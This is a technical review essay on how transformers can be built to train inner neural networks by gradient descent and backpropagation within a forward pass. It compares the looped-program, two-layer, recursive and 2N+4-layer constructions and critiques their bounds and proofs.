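The multiplication function returns AᵀB for inputs A and B, so the forward part of the program has to transpose each weight matrix before using it. Instruction 9 sends an error signal back through a weight matrix, a step that linear regression lacks. This step requires multiplying by the transpose of V(2), so the program can pass V(2) to the function unchanged and complete the step in a single instruction.

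Multiplying by the slopes takes more steps, because none of the functions multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The program spreads z(1) and V(2)ᵀs(2) over consecutive memory cells and loops over the hidden neurons. For neuron k, it computes σ(z(1)ₖ), subtracts this from 1, multiplies the two numbers to get the slope, and multiplies the slope by the neuron's entry of V(2)ᵀs(2). It then adds one to the addresses in two of its own instructions, so the next iteration handles the next neuron. The program can edit its instructions because they are token vectors like any others.

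The printed version of this loop computes its exit flag only once, before the loop starts, so it skips the slope calculation and never stops. Counting the remaining neurons and checking that count in every round would fix this error without any new function.

A second, shorter program repeats the training step for each example, for as many passes over the examples as the user requests. Unlike the linear-regression constructions, this one does not use attention to sum over all examples at once. The program stops when the trained weights are in memory, but running instructions 1 to 7 again with the query's address would produce a prediction. With that addition, the construction meets all four of the earlier conditions for backpropagation inside a transformer.

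### Size and accuracy

Transposition is the deepest function the program needs, taking four layers to flatten the matrix, rearrange its entries and reassemble them. With the nine layers for the other steps, this makes the 13 layers that Giannou and colleagues state for SGD on a two-layer network. They also state that one head is enough, which seems too low. Their general theorem adds up the heads of all functions, and this program uses at least five functions with one head each. The proof in the conference version also uses three heads just to copy data to the scratchpad.

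The width of the token vectors grows in proportion to d + log n, where n is the number of examples and d must be at least as large as the largest dimension of the inner weight matrices. The log n term comes from the binary addresses.

This width is sufficient because sigmoid is one of the built-in functions. For another activation function, the transformer has to approximate both the function and its slope by sums of sigmoids. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of sigmoids, so halving the error requires four times as many. Each sigmoid needs its own attention head or, in an alternative version, additional width. To limit the error over a whole training run, the number of heads has to grow polynomially with the number of updates.

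Errors also build up from one instruction to the next, because FLEQ stores real numbers, which the transformer cannot round to the nearest bit as it does for SUBLEQ. If the matrices have norm at most 1, and so never enlarge a vector, an error of at most ε/T in each of T instructions keeps the total within ε. For larger matrices, the permitted error per instruction must be divided by the norm to the power T. With a norm of 2 and 500 instructions, the permitted error is about 10¹⁵⁰ times smaller, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits.

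In theory, a larger λ and a smaller c achieve any accuracy without additional layers, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the program would work at the precision of actual hardware. The bound describes the worst case, so a real run might do far better. In the conference version, Giannou and colleagues list the lack of a thorough finite-precision analysis and of efficiency experiments among their limitations.

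### Unrolling the loop

A program that executes T instructions needs T runs through the 13 layers. Each run's output vectors become the next run's input vectors, with no other processing in between, so the whole computation is the same as one forward pass through 13T layers, with the same weights in every block of 13. The designer has to specify only 13 different layers, but a transformer that performs this training in a single forward pass, without a loop, needs all 13T.

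T is large even for small inner networks. With the loop over neurons repaired as described above, one training step takes about 27 + 10K instructions for K hidden neurons. For 50 hidden neurons, that is 527 instructions, or 6,851 layers, and one pass over 20 examples takes about 137,000 layers. Most of these layers come from handling the slopes one neuron at a time. If the transformer had a function for entry-by-entry products that fitted into four layers, a training step would take about 24 instructions and 312 layers for any number of hidden neurons. Giannou and colleagues say that their design may not be the most efficient, since they wanted to demonstrate what looped transformers can do.

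Each layer added to the inner network requires its own instructions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. A deeper inner network therefore needs a longer program and more loops, while the outer transformer keeps its 13 layers. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. According to Giannou and colleagues, a transformer that runs iterative algorithms such as SGD needs either a loop or a size that grows with the length of the computation, unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.

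They present their constant depth as an improvement on earlier constructions, whose depth grows with the number of gradient steps. The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear-attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues can use the same matrices at every step, so it could also be looped and counted as a one-layer transformer. The real advances are that the inner network has a hidden layer and that the outer weights no longer contain the learning algorithm.

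Putting the algorithm in the prompt makes the transformer very general. With other programs, the same design inverts matrices by Newton's method or finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector. But the prompt must then state the learning algorithm in full, whereas in ordinary in-context learning it contains only examples. Given only examples, this transformer would have no program to run and would learn nothing. A designer could add the training program to every prompt as a fixed prefix, since the program depends on the data only through addresses and dimensions. The prefix would then count as part of the model, and training would have to produce it along with the weights.

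Ordinary language models also lack the loop. When they generate text, they add one token to the input after each run instead of replacing the whole input with their output vectors. Giannou and colleagues think models such as GPT-3 could conceivably use similar internal subroutines, but they advise caution because their way of designing the weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Looping itself does not seem to be an obstacle to training. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang et al. (2023) trained looped transformers to fit data, though not to execute instructions. These models solved linear regression and other data-fitting tasks as well as unlooped ones, with far fewer parameters.

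## Two-layer and n-layer networks by approximation and recursion

For an inner network with one hidden layer, Bai and colleagues' construction needs only two outer layers per gradient step, however many hidden neurons there are. The looped program, once unrolled, took 6,851 layers for 50 hidden neurons. Their construction uses fewer layers because it does in parallel what the program does in sequence, but it needs a very large number of attention heads.

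### Smooth functions from ReLUs

Training a network involves functions that a ReLU transformer does not have built in, such as the sigmoid, its slope and the derivative of the loss. Bai and colleagues approximate each of them by a sum of ReLUs:

f(t) ≈ Σₘ cₘ ReLU(aₘt + bₘ),  for m = 1, …, M

The graph of such a sum consists of straight segments, and each term bends it at one point. Three ReLUs and a constant give a rough sigmoid between −4 and 4:

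σ(t) ≈ 0.018 + 0.0506 ReLU(t + 4) + 0.1398 ReLU(t + 2) − 0.1398 ReLU(t − 2)

At t = 1 this gives 0.690 instead of 0.731, an error of 0.041, which is about the largest in the chosen range. Seven ReLUs, with segments of length 1, reduce the largest error to 0.012. The approximation fails outside the chosen range. At t = 10 the formula gives 1.29, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

With several variables, each ReLU acts on a weighted sum of them. This covers multiplication, because the product ab is itself a smooth function of a and b. One way to see it is to write the product as a difference of squares and replace the squares by straight segments:

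ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

t² ≈ ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) + 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(−t − 1),  for −2 ≤ t ≤ 2

Eight ReLUs can then multiply any two numbers between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0625. The error is that large for 0.75 and 0.25, for example, whose product comes out as 0.125 instead of 0.1875. Sixteen ReLUs reduce the largest error to 0.016.

For smooth functions, Bai and colleagues adapt an existing result that writes the function as a weighted average over infinitely many ReLUs, then sample M of them at random. The sampling error falls as 1/√M, so an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε² ReLUs, up to a logarithmic factor. Placing the bends by hand is much more efficient for the sigmoid and the product, where doubling the number of segments divides the error by about four. The 1/ε² figure is therefore an upper limit, and the functions being approximated may need far fewer ReLUs.

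### Two layers per gradient step

Let vₖ be row k of V(1) and uₖ the k-th entry of V(2). The inner network has a single output without an activation function:

p(2) = Σₖ uₖ r(vₖᵀx),  for k = 1, …, K

If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to p(2), one example contributes these gradients:

∂ℓ/∂uₖ = g r(vₖᵀx),  ∂ℓ/∂vₖ = g uₖ r′(vₖᵀx) x

The factor g uₖ r′(vₖᵀx) is the error signal s(1)ₖ. Every token vector holds its example and a copy of all the inner weights. Each of the four sublayers performs a different step.

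The first attention sublayer computes the predictions. In each head, the query contains xᵢ, the key contains vₖ and the value contains uₖ, so the score is aₘvₖᵀxᵢ + bₘ. Applying the attention's ReLU to this score gives one term of the sum for r. There are M heads for each of the K hidden neurons, and their outputs add up to the prediction for example i. Summing over all positions, as attention does, isn't a problem here because every position holds the same inner weights.

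The first MLP computes g from the prediction and the label. This is a subtraction for the squared loss, while other losses require another sum of ReLUs. The flag tᵢ makes the MLP set g to zero at the query's position.

The second attention sublayer computes the averaged gradient and the update. The query contains uₖ and vₖ, and the key contains gⱼ and xⱼ. Attention multiplies queries by keys exactly, so the scores can contain both uₖgⱼ and vₖᵀxⱼ. The heads only need to approximate the function that maps two numbers s and t to s r′(t), which they do with a sum of ReLUs. Example j's attention weights across these heads therefore add up to its approximate error signal s(1)ₖ. The value is −ηxⱼ, so summing over j gives the gradient step for vₖ. A second group of heads does the same for uₖ. The error signal passes through the hidden layer, as backpropagation requires, but is never stored in a token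 vector.

The second MLP projects the weights back to a bounded set and erases the temporary values. If every weight has to stay between −R and R, two ReLUs per weight are enough:

t ← t − ReLU(t − R) + ReLU(−t − R)

Without the projection step, a weight could drift out of the range in which the sums of ReLUs are accurate. The projection also changes the algorithm, since gradient descent cannot reach a solution with larger weights.

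The table shows one step for the sigmoid network from the looped program, again with x = 1, y = 5, η = 0.1 and starting weights 2 and 3, but without biases. It leaves out approximation errors and limits the weights to the range −3.1 to 3.1.

| Sublayer | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First attention | Prediction p(2) | 2.642 |
| First MLP | Loss derivative g | −2.358 |
| Second attention | V(1), V(2) after the gradient step | 2.074, 3.208 |
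| Second MLP | V(1), V(2) after projection | 2.074, 3.1 |

Stacking this pair of layers ℓ times gives ℓ gradient steps. One more attention layer, built like the first sublayer, applies the trained weights to the query. The construction then meets all four conditions for backpropagation inside a forward pass, without a program in the prompt. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) also repeats a block of two attention and two feed-forward layers. An initial layer sets up features, and the repeated blocks perform inexact proximal gradient steps on them, a method related to projected gradient descent.

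The construction's largest requirement is the number of attention heads. With 50 hidden neurons and 100 ReLUs for each approximated function, the second attention sublayer has 50 × (100 + 100) = 10,000 heads. The number of ReLUs needed for a given accuracy depends on the size of the weights and inputs and on how sharply the functions curve.

The inner activation function and the loss must both have four continuous derivatives, which rules out inner networks with ReLUs but allows sigmoid networks. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and no continuous function can approximate the slope with an error below ½ near the jump.

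In the theorem, all inner weights also start at zero. With an activation function such as tanh, for which r(0) = 0, every gradient is zero and exact gradient descent never changes the weights. With a sigmoid the weights change, but all hidden neurons receive the same gradients and stay identical, so the K neurons are equivalent to one. The result for a single step holds for any current weights, so an extra MLP at the beginning could easily fix both problems by writing more suitable starting weights into the slots.

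### Recursion for deeper inner networks

Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *In-context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers*, extend the construction to inner networks with N layers. They also allow the outer transformer to use other activation functions, including sigmoid, arctan and softplus. The function must still act on each attention score separately, which excludes softmax because it rescales the scores together.

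The inner forward pass takes N − 1 attention sublayers. Each of them computes the next layer's pre-activations from the previous ones, and the last one produces the prediction. An MLP then computes the loss derivative g. For the gradient, Wang and colleagues use the fact that each pre-activation z(N−1)ₖ is the output of a smaller network with N − 1 layers. For any weight θ below the last layer, the chain rule gives:

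∂p(N)/∂θ = Σₖ uₖ r′(z(N−1)ₖ) ∂z(N−1)ₖ/∂θ

If a transformer can compute the derivatives on the right in a(N−1) layers, it needs only some further layers for the rest:

a(N) = a(N−1) + O(N)

The number of layers per gradient step grows as N². The steps of the proof add roughly N + 1 layers at each level. Using that figure and starting from two layers for N = 2 gives 6 layers per gradient step for N = 3, 11 for N = 4 and 62 for N = 10.

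This recursion applies the chain rule in the opposite order from backpropagation. It starts with the derivatives of the lowest layers, works upwards, and multiplies by g only at the end. It computes the same gradient but passes no error signals from the last layer to the first, so for more than one hidden layer the construction doesn't meet the second of the four conditions. It can also require more storage. For an inner network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and one output, backpropagation stores 101 error signals per example, while the recursion stores 50,000 derivatives, one for each pairing of the 50 neurons in the second hidden layer with the 1,000 weights in the first.

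Quadratic growth in depth seems avoidable as well. The recursion's layer count includes a new forward pass for every smaller network, although the outer transformer has already stored the pre-activations from that pass. Reusing them would leave a constant number of layers per level, so the total would grow in proportion to N. The later construction by Wu and colleagues, which does pass error signals backwards, needs 2N + 4 layers per step.

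The printed proof also has a gap. To multiply the slope r′(z(N−1)ₖ) by the derivative of z(N−1)ₖ, it takes the slope from the query at position i and the derivative from the key at position j. Both numbers have to belong to the same example, but attention sums over all j, so it also multiplies the slope of example i by the derivatives of every other example. The two-layer construction didn't have this problem with the inner weights because they are the same at every position. An MLP can repair the step, since it acts on one token vector at a time and can approximate the product by a sum of ReLUs. The repair requires a few more layers and a wider MLP, because the outer transformer then has to form all 50,000 products in the example above separately.

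### Deep and narrow inner networks

Wang and colleagues bound the number of heads in each layer by O(NK²/ε²), where K is the largest width in the inner network, including the input. They say that this improves on the two-layer result of Bai and colleagues by a logarithmic factor. The improvement is doubtful, because their lemma bounds the average approximation error over the range, while the proof needs a bound on the largest error. Since the bound grows linearly with the inner network's depth N and quadratically with its width, Wang and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow inner networks can be simulated more efficiently than shallow, wide ones.

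The product NK² is roughly the number of weights in the inner network, so the bound mostly means that more weights need more heads. A network with 2 layers of width 100 and one with 8 layers of width 50 both have NK² = 20,000, but by the count above, a gradient step takes 2 outer layers for the first and 41 for the second. A deep inner network needs a smaller outer transformer only if it can represent the target function with many fewer weights.

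For some functions, a third layer can greatly reduce the width a network needs. The main example of Wang and colleagues is the indicator function of a ball, which is 1 for inputs inside the ball and 0 outside. They rely on earlier results showing that a three-layer network can approximate this function with a width that grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions, while a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially for some distributions of inputs. Intuitively, whether a point is inside the ball depends on the sum of its squared coordinates. One hidden layer can approximate the squares, as with t² above, and a second can test whether their sum is below the threshold.

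For an allowed approximation error δ, the width is about δ^(−1/2) with three layers and at least exp(δ^(−1/4)) with two. If all constants were 1, an error of δ = 10⁻⁸ would require a width of 10,000 with three layers and about 10⁴³ with two. The theorem then requires O(1/(δε²)) heads per outer layer. This count omits a term in the bound on the three-layer width that grows with the square of the input dimension, so the true number of heads may be higher for inputs with many dimensions.

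The advantage of depth is more limited for smooth functions. A deep inner network needs fewer heads than one with a fixed number L of layers if the function has more than 2(L − 1)d bounded derivatives. With d = 20 inputs and L = 3, the function must have more than 80 bounded derivatives. The theorem behind this result also uses inner networks with ReLUs, whose slopes jump, so approximating r′ is difficult for the same reason as before.

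Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads on prompts from random three-layer networks with 20 inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. Its loss followed the curve of a gradient descent baseline, which they take as support for their theory. But this transformer cannot be running their construction, which stores all the inner network's weights in every token vector. The inner network has 3,550 weights, and each token vector has 256 numbers.

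### Errors over many steps

Both constructions compute each gradient with a small error ε, and how these errors accumulate over many training steps depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and the step size is not too large, a gradient step never moves two parameter settings further apart, so the errors add up without being amplified. Bai and colleagues prove that for convex problems such as logistic regression, the distance from exact gradient descent grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

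The loss of a network with a hidden layer is generally not convex, and a step can push two nearby points apart. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the bound of Bai and colleagues after ℓ steps is:

‖ŵ(ℓ) − w(ℓ)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)^ℓ ε/β

Here ŵ(ℓ) are the weights in the outer transformer and w(ℓ) are those of exact gradient descent. With η = 0.1 and β = 1, the factor after 100 steps is about 14,000. To compensate, each gradient would have to be 14,000 times more accurate. The number of heads grows as 1/ε², so each layer would need about 190 million times as many.

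This growth can occur in a small network. Suppose the network predicts u tanh(vx) and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with a step size of 0.1. Exact gradient descent from u = v = 0 never changes the weights, so the prediction stays at 0. If an approximation error moves both weights to 0.001, they grow by about 10% per step, become 117 times larger after 50 steps, and eventually fit the example, so the error helps in this case. An error of −0.001 in both weights leads to the opposite final weights. The two runs therefore end with very different weights, but they make identical predictions because changing the sign of both u and v leaves u tanh(vx) the same.

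Ordinary networks are also sensitive to tiny changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed one of two identical networks, then trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the two networks to different minima, with higher loss on the straight line between them. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for most training runs. Kwok and colleagues trained the networks until they performed similarly, so reaching a different minimum need not make a network worse.

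For in-context learning the quality of the predictions matters more than the exact path. Bai and colleagues have a second result that does not involve the path at all. For a step size of at most 1/β, the average squared length of the gradient over ℓ steps is at most:

8(L(w(0)) − L_min)/(ηℓ) + 10ε²

With a projection, the bound applies to the step actually taken, divided by η. The errors do not build up here. If the loss starts 1 above its minimum, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.08 + 0.025 = 0.105. However, those steps require 2,000 outer layers. A small gradient also does not guarantee a small loss, since the tanh network has a gradient of exactly zero at its useless starting point.

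Wang and colleagues promise more, namely that the inner weights end up close to the best ones. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some α > 0. Their bound on the distance to the best weights w* is:

‖ŵ(ℓ) − w*‖ ≤ [(1 + ηβ)^ℓ/β + (1 − 2ηαβ/(α + β))^(ℓ/2)] ε

The second term should describe how far exact gradient descent still is from w*. But if ε were zero, the bound would make that distance zero after any number of steps, which cannot be right. The proof supports a second term multiplied by the distance between the starting weights and w*, not by ε.

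This correction undermines their remark on step sizes. They suggest making η proportional to 1/ℓ, because the first term then stays bounded as the transformer gets deeper. But more layers would only divide the same amount of training into finer steps. With α = 1, β = 10 and η = 1/ℓ, the first term approaches 2,200ε, and the second leaves about 40% of the initial distance, however many layers there are. Strong convexity allows a better argument. With a small enough fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance between two points by at most 1 − ηα, so old errors shrink and their total never exceeds ε/α. The conclusion of Wang and colleagues would then hold after enough steps.

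The larger problem is the assumption that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, but the tanh network's loss has at least two, at (u, v) and (−u, −v), and is higher halfway between them. In larger networks, swapping hidden neurons also gives multiple minima. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, study networks that sum the outputs of k ReLU neurons and learn from data produced by another such network. If both networks have k neurons, the loss has k! separate global minima and is strongly convex only in a neighbourhood of each. If the learning network has even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex even close to its minima.

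Wang and colleagues use the multi-step bound to show that the transformer's final predictions are accurate for the indicator function and for smooth functions. Those guarantees therefore do not hold for inner networks in general. The claim about a single approximate gradient step does not need convexity, so it holds once the proof is repaired.

The PL* condition, proposed in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020), might replace strong convexity. It requires the squared gradient to be always at least 2μ times the loss for some μ > 0, so gradient descent cannot stall while the loss is positive. With gradient errors of at most ε and a suitable step size, a short calculation shows that the loss falls until it reaches about ε²/(2μ). Sufficiently wide networks satisfy the condition over much of their parameter space. Safran and colleagues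 prove that a closely related condition fails near the minima in their setting, so a few extra neurons are not enough. Kwok and colleagues likewise found training more stable in wider and shallower networks. The inner networks easiest to train reliably with inexact gradients are thus wide, whereas the bound on heads favours narrow ones.

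## Training an N-layer network with 2N + 4 layers per step

Wang and colleagues apply the chain rule from the inner network's lowest layer upwards, which makes their construction deep and requires storing many derivatives. Wu and colleagues start from the loss. Their outer transformer computes the error signals s(N), s(N−1), …, s(1) and writes each into the token vector. It needs 2N + 4 layers for one gradient step on an N-layer inner network. For N = 10, that is 24 layers, compared with about 62 for the earlier construction.

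Wu and colleagues use the standard backpropagation recursion, s(j) = r′(z(j)) ⊙ (V(j+1)ᵀ s(j+1)), in different notation, although they describe their formula as the first explicit expression for the gradient of an N-layer network. Their contribution is to assign each piece of this recursion to a layer of a transformer.

### One gradient step, layer by layer

The inner network has d inputs and d outputs, though a second theorem allows these numbers to differ. It has K neurons in each hidden layer and no biases, and it applies the activation function r in the output layer too. In the table, p, r′ and s are the activations, slopes and error signals of all N layers, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction.

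| Layers | Type | Token vector afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | [x; y; w; 0; 1; t] |
| 1 to N | Attention | [x; y; w; p; 0; 1; t] |
| N + 1 | Attention | [x; y; w; p; r′; 0; 1; t] |
| N + 2 | MLP | [x; y; w; p; r′; g; 0; 1; t] |
| N + 3 to 2N + 2 | Element-wise multiplication | [x; y; w; p; r′; g; s; 0; 1; t] |
| 2N + 3 | Attention | [x; y; w − η∇L; p; r′; g; s; 0; 1; t] |
| 2N + 4 | MLP | [x; y; projected w − η∇L; 0; 1; t] |

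Layers 1 to N run the inner forward pass, one inner layer each. The query contains p(j−1) for the token's own example, and the key contains row k of V(j), so their product is the pre-activation z(j)ₖ. Several heads together approximate r by a sum of ReLUs, as in the two-layer construction.

Layer N + 1 handles the slopes for all neurons at once in the same way. A separate layer for this seems unnecessary. The slope r′(z(j)ₖ) depends on the same pre-activation as p(j)ₖ, so additional heads in layers 1 to N could write it. The MLP in layer N + 2 then computes g from the prediction and the label. The flag t again makes g zero for the query, so all of the query's error signals are also zero.

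The next N layers carry out the backward pass with a special kind of attention, in which each token attends only to itself and uses the raw score:

h ← h + Σₘ ⟨Qₘh, Kₘh⟩ Uₘh

Each head multiplies a query, a key and a value, all taken from the same token vector. To compute s(j)ₖ, a head takes column k of V(j+1) as the query, s(j+1) as the key and the slope r′(z(j)ₖ) as the value. The result is entry k of the recursion, so K heads compute the whole error signal exactly.

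Layer 2N + 3 uses ordinary attention again, this time to update w. The query is the constant 1, the key contains an error signal s(j)ₖ, and the value contains −η p(j−1), rescaled to undo attention's division by the number of tokens. Because the attention weights pass through a ReLU, each error signal needs two heads, one for positive and one for negative values. Key and value come from the same token, so attention multiplies each error signal by the activations of the same example, then sums the products over the examples, as the gradient requires. All tokens have the same query, so they receive the same update and their copies of w stay identical for the next step.

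The last MLP projects the weights and erases the temporary values, as in the two-layer construction.

For example, training an inner network with N = 2 layers takes eight transformer layers per step. Suppose each inner layer has one neuron and the activation function r(t) = t², whose slope is 2t. The training example is x = 1, y = 1, the weights are V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 0.5, the loss is ½(p(2) − y)², and the step size is 0.1.

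| Layer | Type | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention | p(1) = (V(1)x)² | 1 |
| 2 | Attention | p(2) = (V(2)p(1))² | 0.25 |
| 3 | Attention | Slopes 2z(1), 2z(2) | 2, 1 |
| 4 | MLP | g = p(2) − y | −0.75 |
| 5 | Element-wise multiplication | s(2) = 1 × g | −0.75 |
| 6 | Element-wise multiplication | s(1) = 2 × V(2) × s(2) | −0.75 |
| 7 | Attention | V(1) − η s(1)x, V(2) − η s(2)p(1) | 1.075, 0.575 |
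| 8 | MLP | V(1), V(2) after projection | 1.075, 0.575 |

The projection leaves both weights unchanged if they are within the permitted range. (The paper's loss has a factor of 1/(2n) instead of 1/n, so the same step would need η = 0.2.) With the new weights, the prediction for x = 1 rises from 0.25 to about 0.442.

The theorem covers computing the new weights but not this prediction. To answer the query, the transformer needs another N attention layers, identical to layers 1 to N, after the last gradient step. With these layers, the construction meets all four conditions for backpropagation inside a forward pass. Unlike the construction of Bai and colleagues, it also stores every error signal in its own slot.

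The values in the table hold only if the approximations are exact. For t = 0.5, the four-ReLU formula for t² from the previous section gives 0.5 instead of 0.25. The prediction p(2) is then 0.5, both error signals are −0.5, and the new weights are 1.05 and 0.55, so the step is two thirds as long as it should be. All of this error comes from layer 2, since layers 5 to 7 multiply exactly and just pass on the errors they receive.

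### The bounds in the theorem

The main theorem takes as given a limit on the size of the inputs, labels and inner weights, a step size η, an accuracy ε and a number of steps ℓ. It assumes that r, r′ and the derivative of the loss each have four continuous derivatives, and that an MLP can perform the projection. A range that limits each weight separately satisfies the second assumption. Then there is a network with (2N + 4)ℓ layers whose stored weights ŵ start at zero and follow

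ŵ(i) = Proj(ŵ(i−1) − η∇L(ŵ(i−1)) + e(i−1)),  with ‖e(i−1)‖ ≤ ηε

The number of heads per layer grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The token vectors have a width of order NK², plus the width of the projection MLP. The size of the outer weights does not depend on ε, so greater accuracy requires more heads but not larger weights. The looped program instead became more accurate through more extreme scaling factors.

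For an inner network with d = 20, K = 50 and N = 4, the slots listed above add up to 7,572 numbers per token. The inner weights take up 7,000 of them, so the activations, slopes and error signals need little space.

The bound on the number of heads hides constants that depend on d, K and N, and it grows exponentially with N, while the depth of the outer transformer grows only linearly. An error in one inner layer passes through all later ones, and according to the proof, each layer can multiply it by √K times the steepest slope of r times the largest norm of a row of weights. With K = 50, sigmoids (whose slope is at most ¼) and rows of norm up to 4, this factor is √50, or about 7. Going from N = 4 to N = 10 then means that r has to be approximated 125,000 times as accurately to guarantee the same error in the prediction. If the number of heads grows as 1/ε², that requires about 16 billion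 times as many heads.

This is a worst case, in which every layer amplifies the error as much as the limits on the weights allow. It also assumes randomly sampled ReLUs. If their bends were placed by hand, the same gain in accuracy would take only about 350 times as many heads. Wu and colleagues outline such an approximation for the sigmoid between −10 and 10, using 80 ReLUs, with a stated error of 0.625. That figure must be much too high, because even the constant ½ is always within 0.5 of the sigmoid. Straight segments of length 1, as in their outline, keep the error to about 0.012.

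Wu and colleagues use Bai and colleagues' bound for general losses, (1 + ηβ)^ℓ ε/β, to limit the error that accumulates over ℓ steps. In the eight-layer example, the weights V(1) = 1.2 and V(2) = 0.694 fit the data almost perfectly, and the gradient near them changes by up to 19.4 per unit of distance. With β = 19.4 and η = 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of 2.94 per step and reaches about 2,500ε after ten steps. To guarantee weights within 0.01 of the exact ones at that point, the error ε in each gradient would have to be at most 0.000004.

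The actual errors in this example grow much more slowly. Near the solution, the loss curves upwards, and a step multiplies a small error in the direction of greatest curvature by 1 − 0.1 × 19.4 = −0.94, which shrinks it slightly. Errors grow only where the loss curves downwards. At the starting weights, it curves downwards in one direction, with a curvature of −2.9, and an error in that direction grows by 29% per step. The bound assumes that every step amplifies errors by the largest possible amount, but no step near a minimum does this.

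### Is the multiplication layer necessary?

Standard transformers have no element-wise multiplication layer. Wu and colleagues add one because attention and MLPs cannot take two numbers a and b from a token vector and output ab. They conclude that ordinary transformer layers cannot achieve the paper's goal without further assumptions.

This is right for exact multiplication within a single token. But the theorem guarantees only an approximate gradient, and the construction already approximates r, r′ and the derivative of the loss. An MLP can approximate a product in the same way. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), which builds transformers for predicting dynamical systems, gives suitable MLP weights for the GeLU formula that Akyürek and colleagues also use.

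Most of the work in the backward pass is computing V(j+1)ᵀs(j+1), which takes K² products between two hidden layers. Ordinary attention can compute these exactly. The query contains the token's own s(j+1), and the key contains a column of V(j+1), which is the same at every position. Two heads per column, one for positive and one for negative scores, give the correct result. The MLP then only has to multiply K numbers by their slopes. For K = 50, this takes 100 heads and, with the sixteen-ReLU product from the previous section, 800 ReLUs. That product formula covers numbers between −1 and 1, so larger ones need rescaling. One standard layer can thus replace each special layer, with a small error.

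The method of Bai and colleagues is another replacement, which uses attention alone. An error signal s(j)ₖ has the form a r′(b), where a is the inner product of s(j+1) with a column of V(j+1), and b is the inner product of p(j−1) with a row of V(j). Both inner products combine the token's own data with weights shared by all tokens, so a single attention score can contain any weighted sum of a and b. A sum of ReLUs of such scores approximates a r′(b). This method makes the separate layer for the slopes redundant too, but it needs many more heads than the special layer, which uses only K.

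The special layer makes the backward pass exact and keeps the number of heads small, but a transformer that runs backpropagation can be built without it. Wu and colleagues describe the layer as a variant of self-attention that keeps only each token's score with itself, and they consider it a minor departure from the standard design.

The construction also orders its layers differently from a standard transformer. It begins with N + 1 attention layers in a row instead of alternating between attention and MLPs. This order still fits a standard transformer, because the residual connection lets a layer skip either part by setting that part's output to zero. If attention and an MLP together count as one layer, as is usual, the construction needs only 2N + 2 layers, because layers N + 1 and N + 2 merge, as do the last two. Using the attention-only replacement for the special layers reduces the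 count to 2N + 1 layers, all of them standard layers with ReLU attention.

### Smooth activation functions

The theorem requires a smooth derivative r′, as the two-layer result does, so it does not cover ReLU networks, even though the abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper describes a transformer that trains an "N-layer ReLU network". The paper's example of a suitable choice is the sigmoid with the squared loss.

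ReLUs would make the inner forward pass easier, because a ReLU transformer can compute them exactly with one head per neuron. Only the slope causes trouble. Two heads can replace its jump at zero by a steep ramp:

r′(t) ≈ [ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − δ)]/δ

With δ = 0.001, this gives the correct slope unless a pre-activation lies between 0 and 0.001. Such cases should be rare, and such a transformer would compute the exact gradient on most prompts. But no choice of δ eliminates them, so the theorem would have to bound how often they occur instead of guaranteeing a small error for every prompt. The outer weights would also grow as 1/δ.

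The gap affects the paper's main application. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, using the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density. Wu and colleagues propose that a transformer could learn this function from a prompt of noisy points and their scores. They combine an earlier theorem, that a ReLU network can approximate the score function, with their own theorem on training a network in context, but their theorem excludes ReLU networks. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function would still leave the argument incomplete, because the existence of good inner weights does not imply that gradient descent reaches them.

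### Starting from zero

In the theorem, the inner weights start at zero, the value in the prompt's empty slots. This causes the same problems as in the two-layer construction, and the added depth causes another.

If r(0) = 0, the gradient is zero whenever N ≥ 2. All activations above the input are zero, so s(j)p(j−1)ᵀ is zero for every layer except the first. In the first layer, s(1) contains the factor V(2)ᵀ, which is also zero. In the eight-layer example, starting at (0, 0) instead of (1, 0.5) would keep the prediction at 0 at every step.

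A sigmoid network does start to learn, since σ(0) = ½, but slowly. In the first step only the last layer's weights change, because the error signals of all lower layers contain a factor of zero. Each later step reaches one layer further down, so V(1) first changes in step N. Until then, the first hidden layer outputs ½ for every input, and the prediction cannot depend on x. For N = 4, the outer transformer needs 48 layers before the inner network's output varies with its input.

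As in the two-layer case, the neurons of each hidden layer stay identical. Approximation errors do not separate them, because the construction uses the same sum of ReLUs for each neuron. Each output of the network can therefore only rise or only fall along one direction in the input space. For instance, the network cannot learn a function that is large near zero and small on both sides, however long it trains.

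An extra MLP at the beginning again solves this. It needs only one hidden unit, which multiplies the constant 1 in each token vector by fixed starting weights w₀. The neurons within a layer must get different weights, for example from a single random draw, and all weights must lie within the permitted range. The multi-step bound would then apply to gradient descent that starts from w₀. Training for ℓ steps takes (2N + 4)ℓ + 1 layers, plus N for the prediction.

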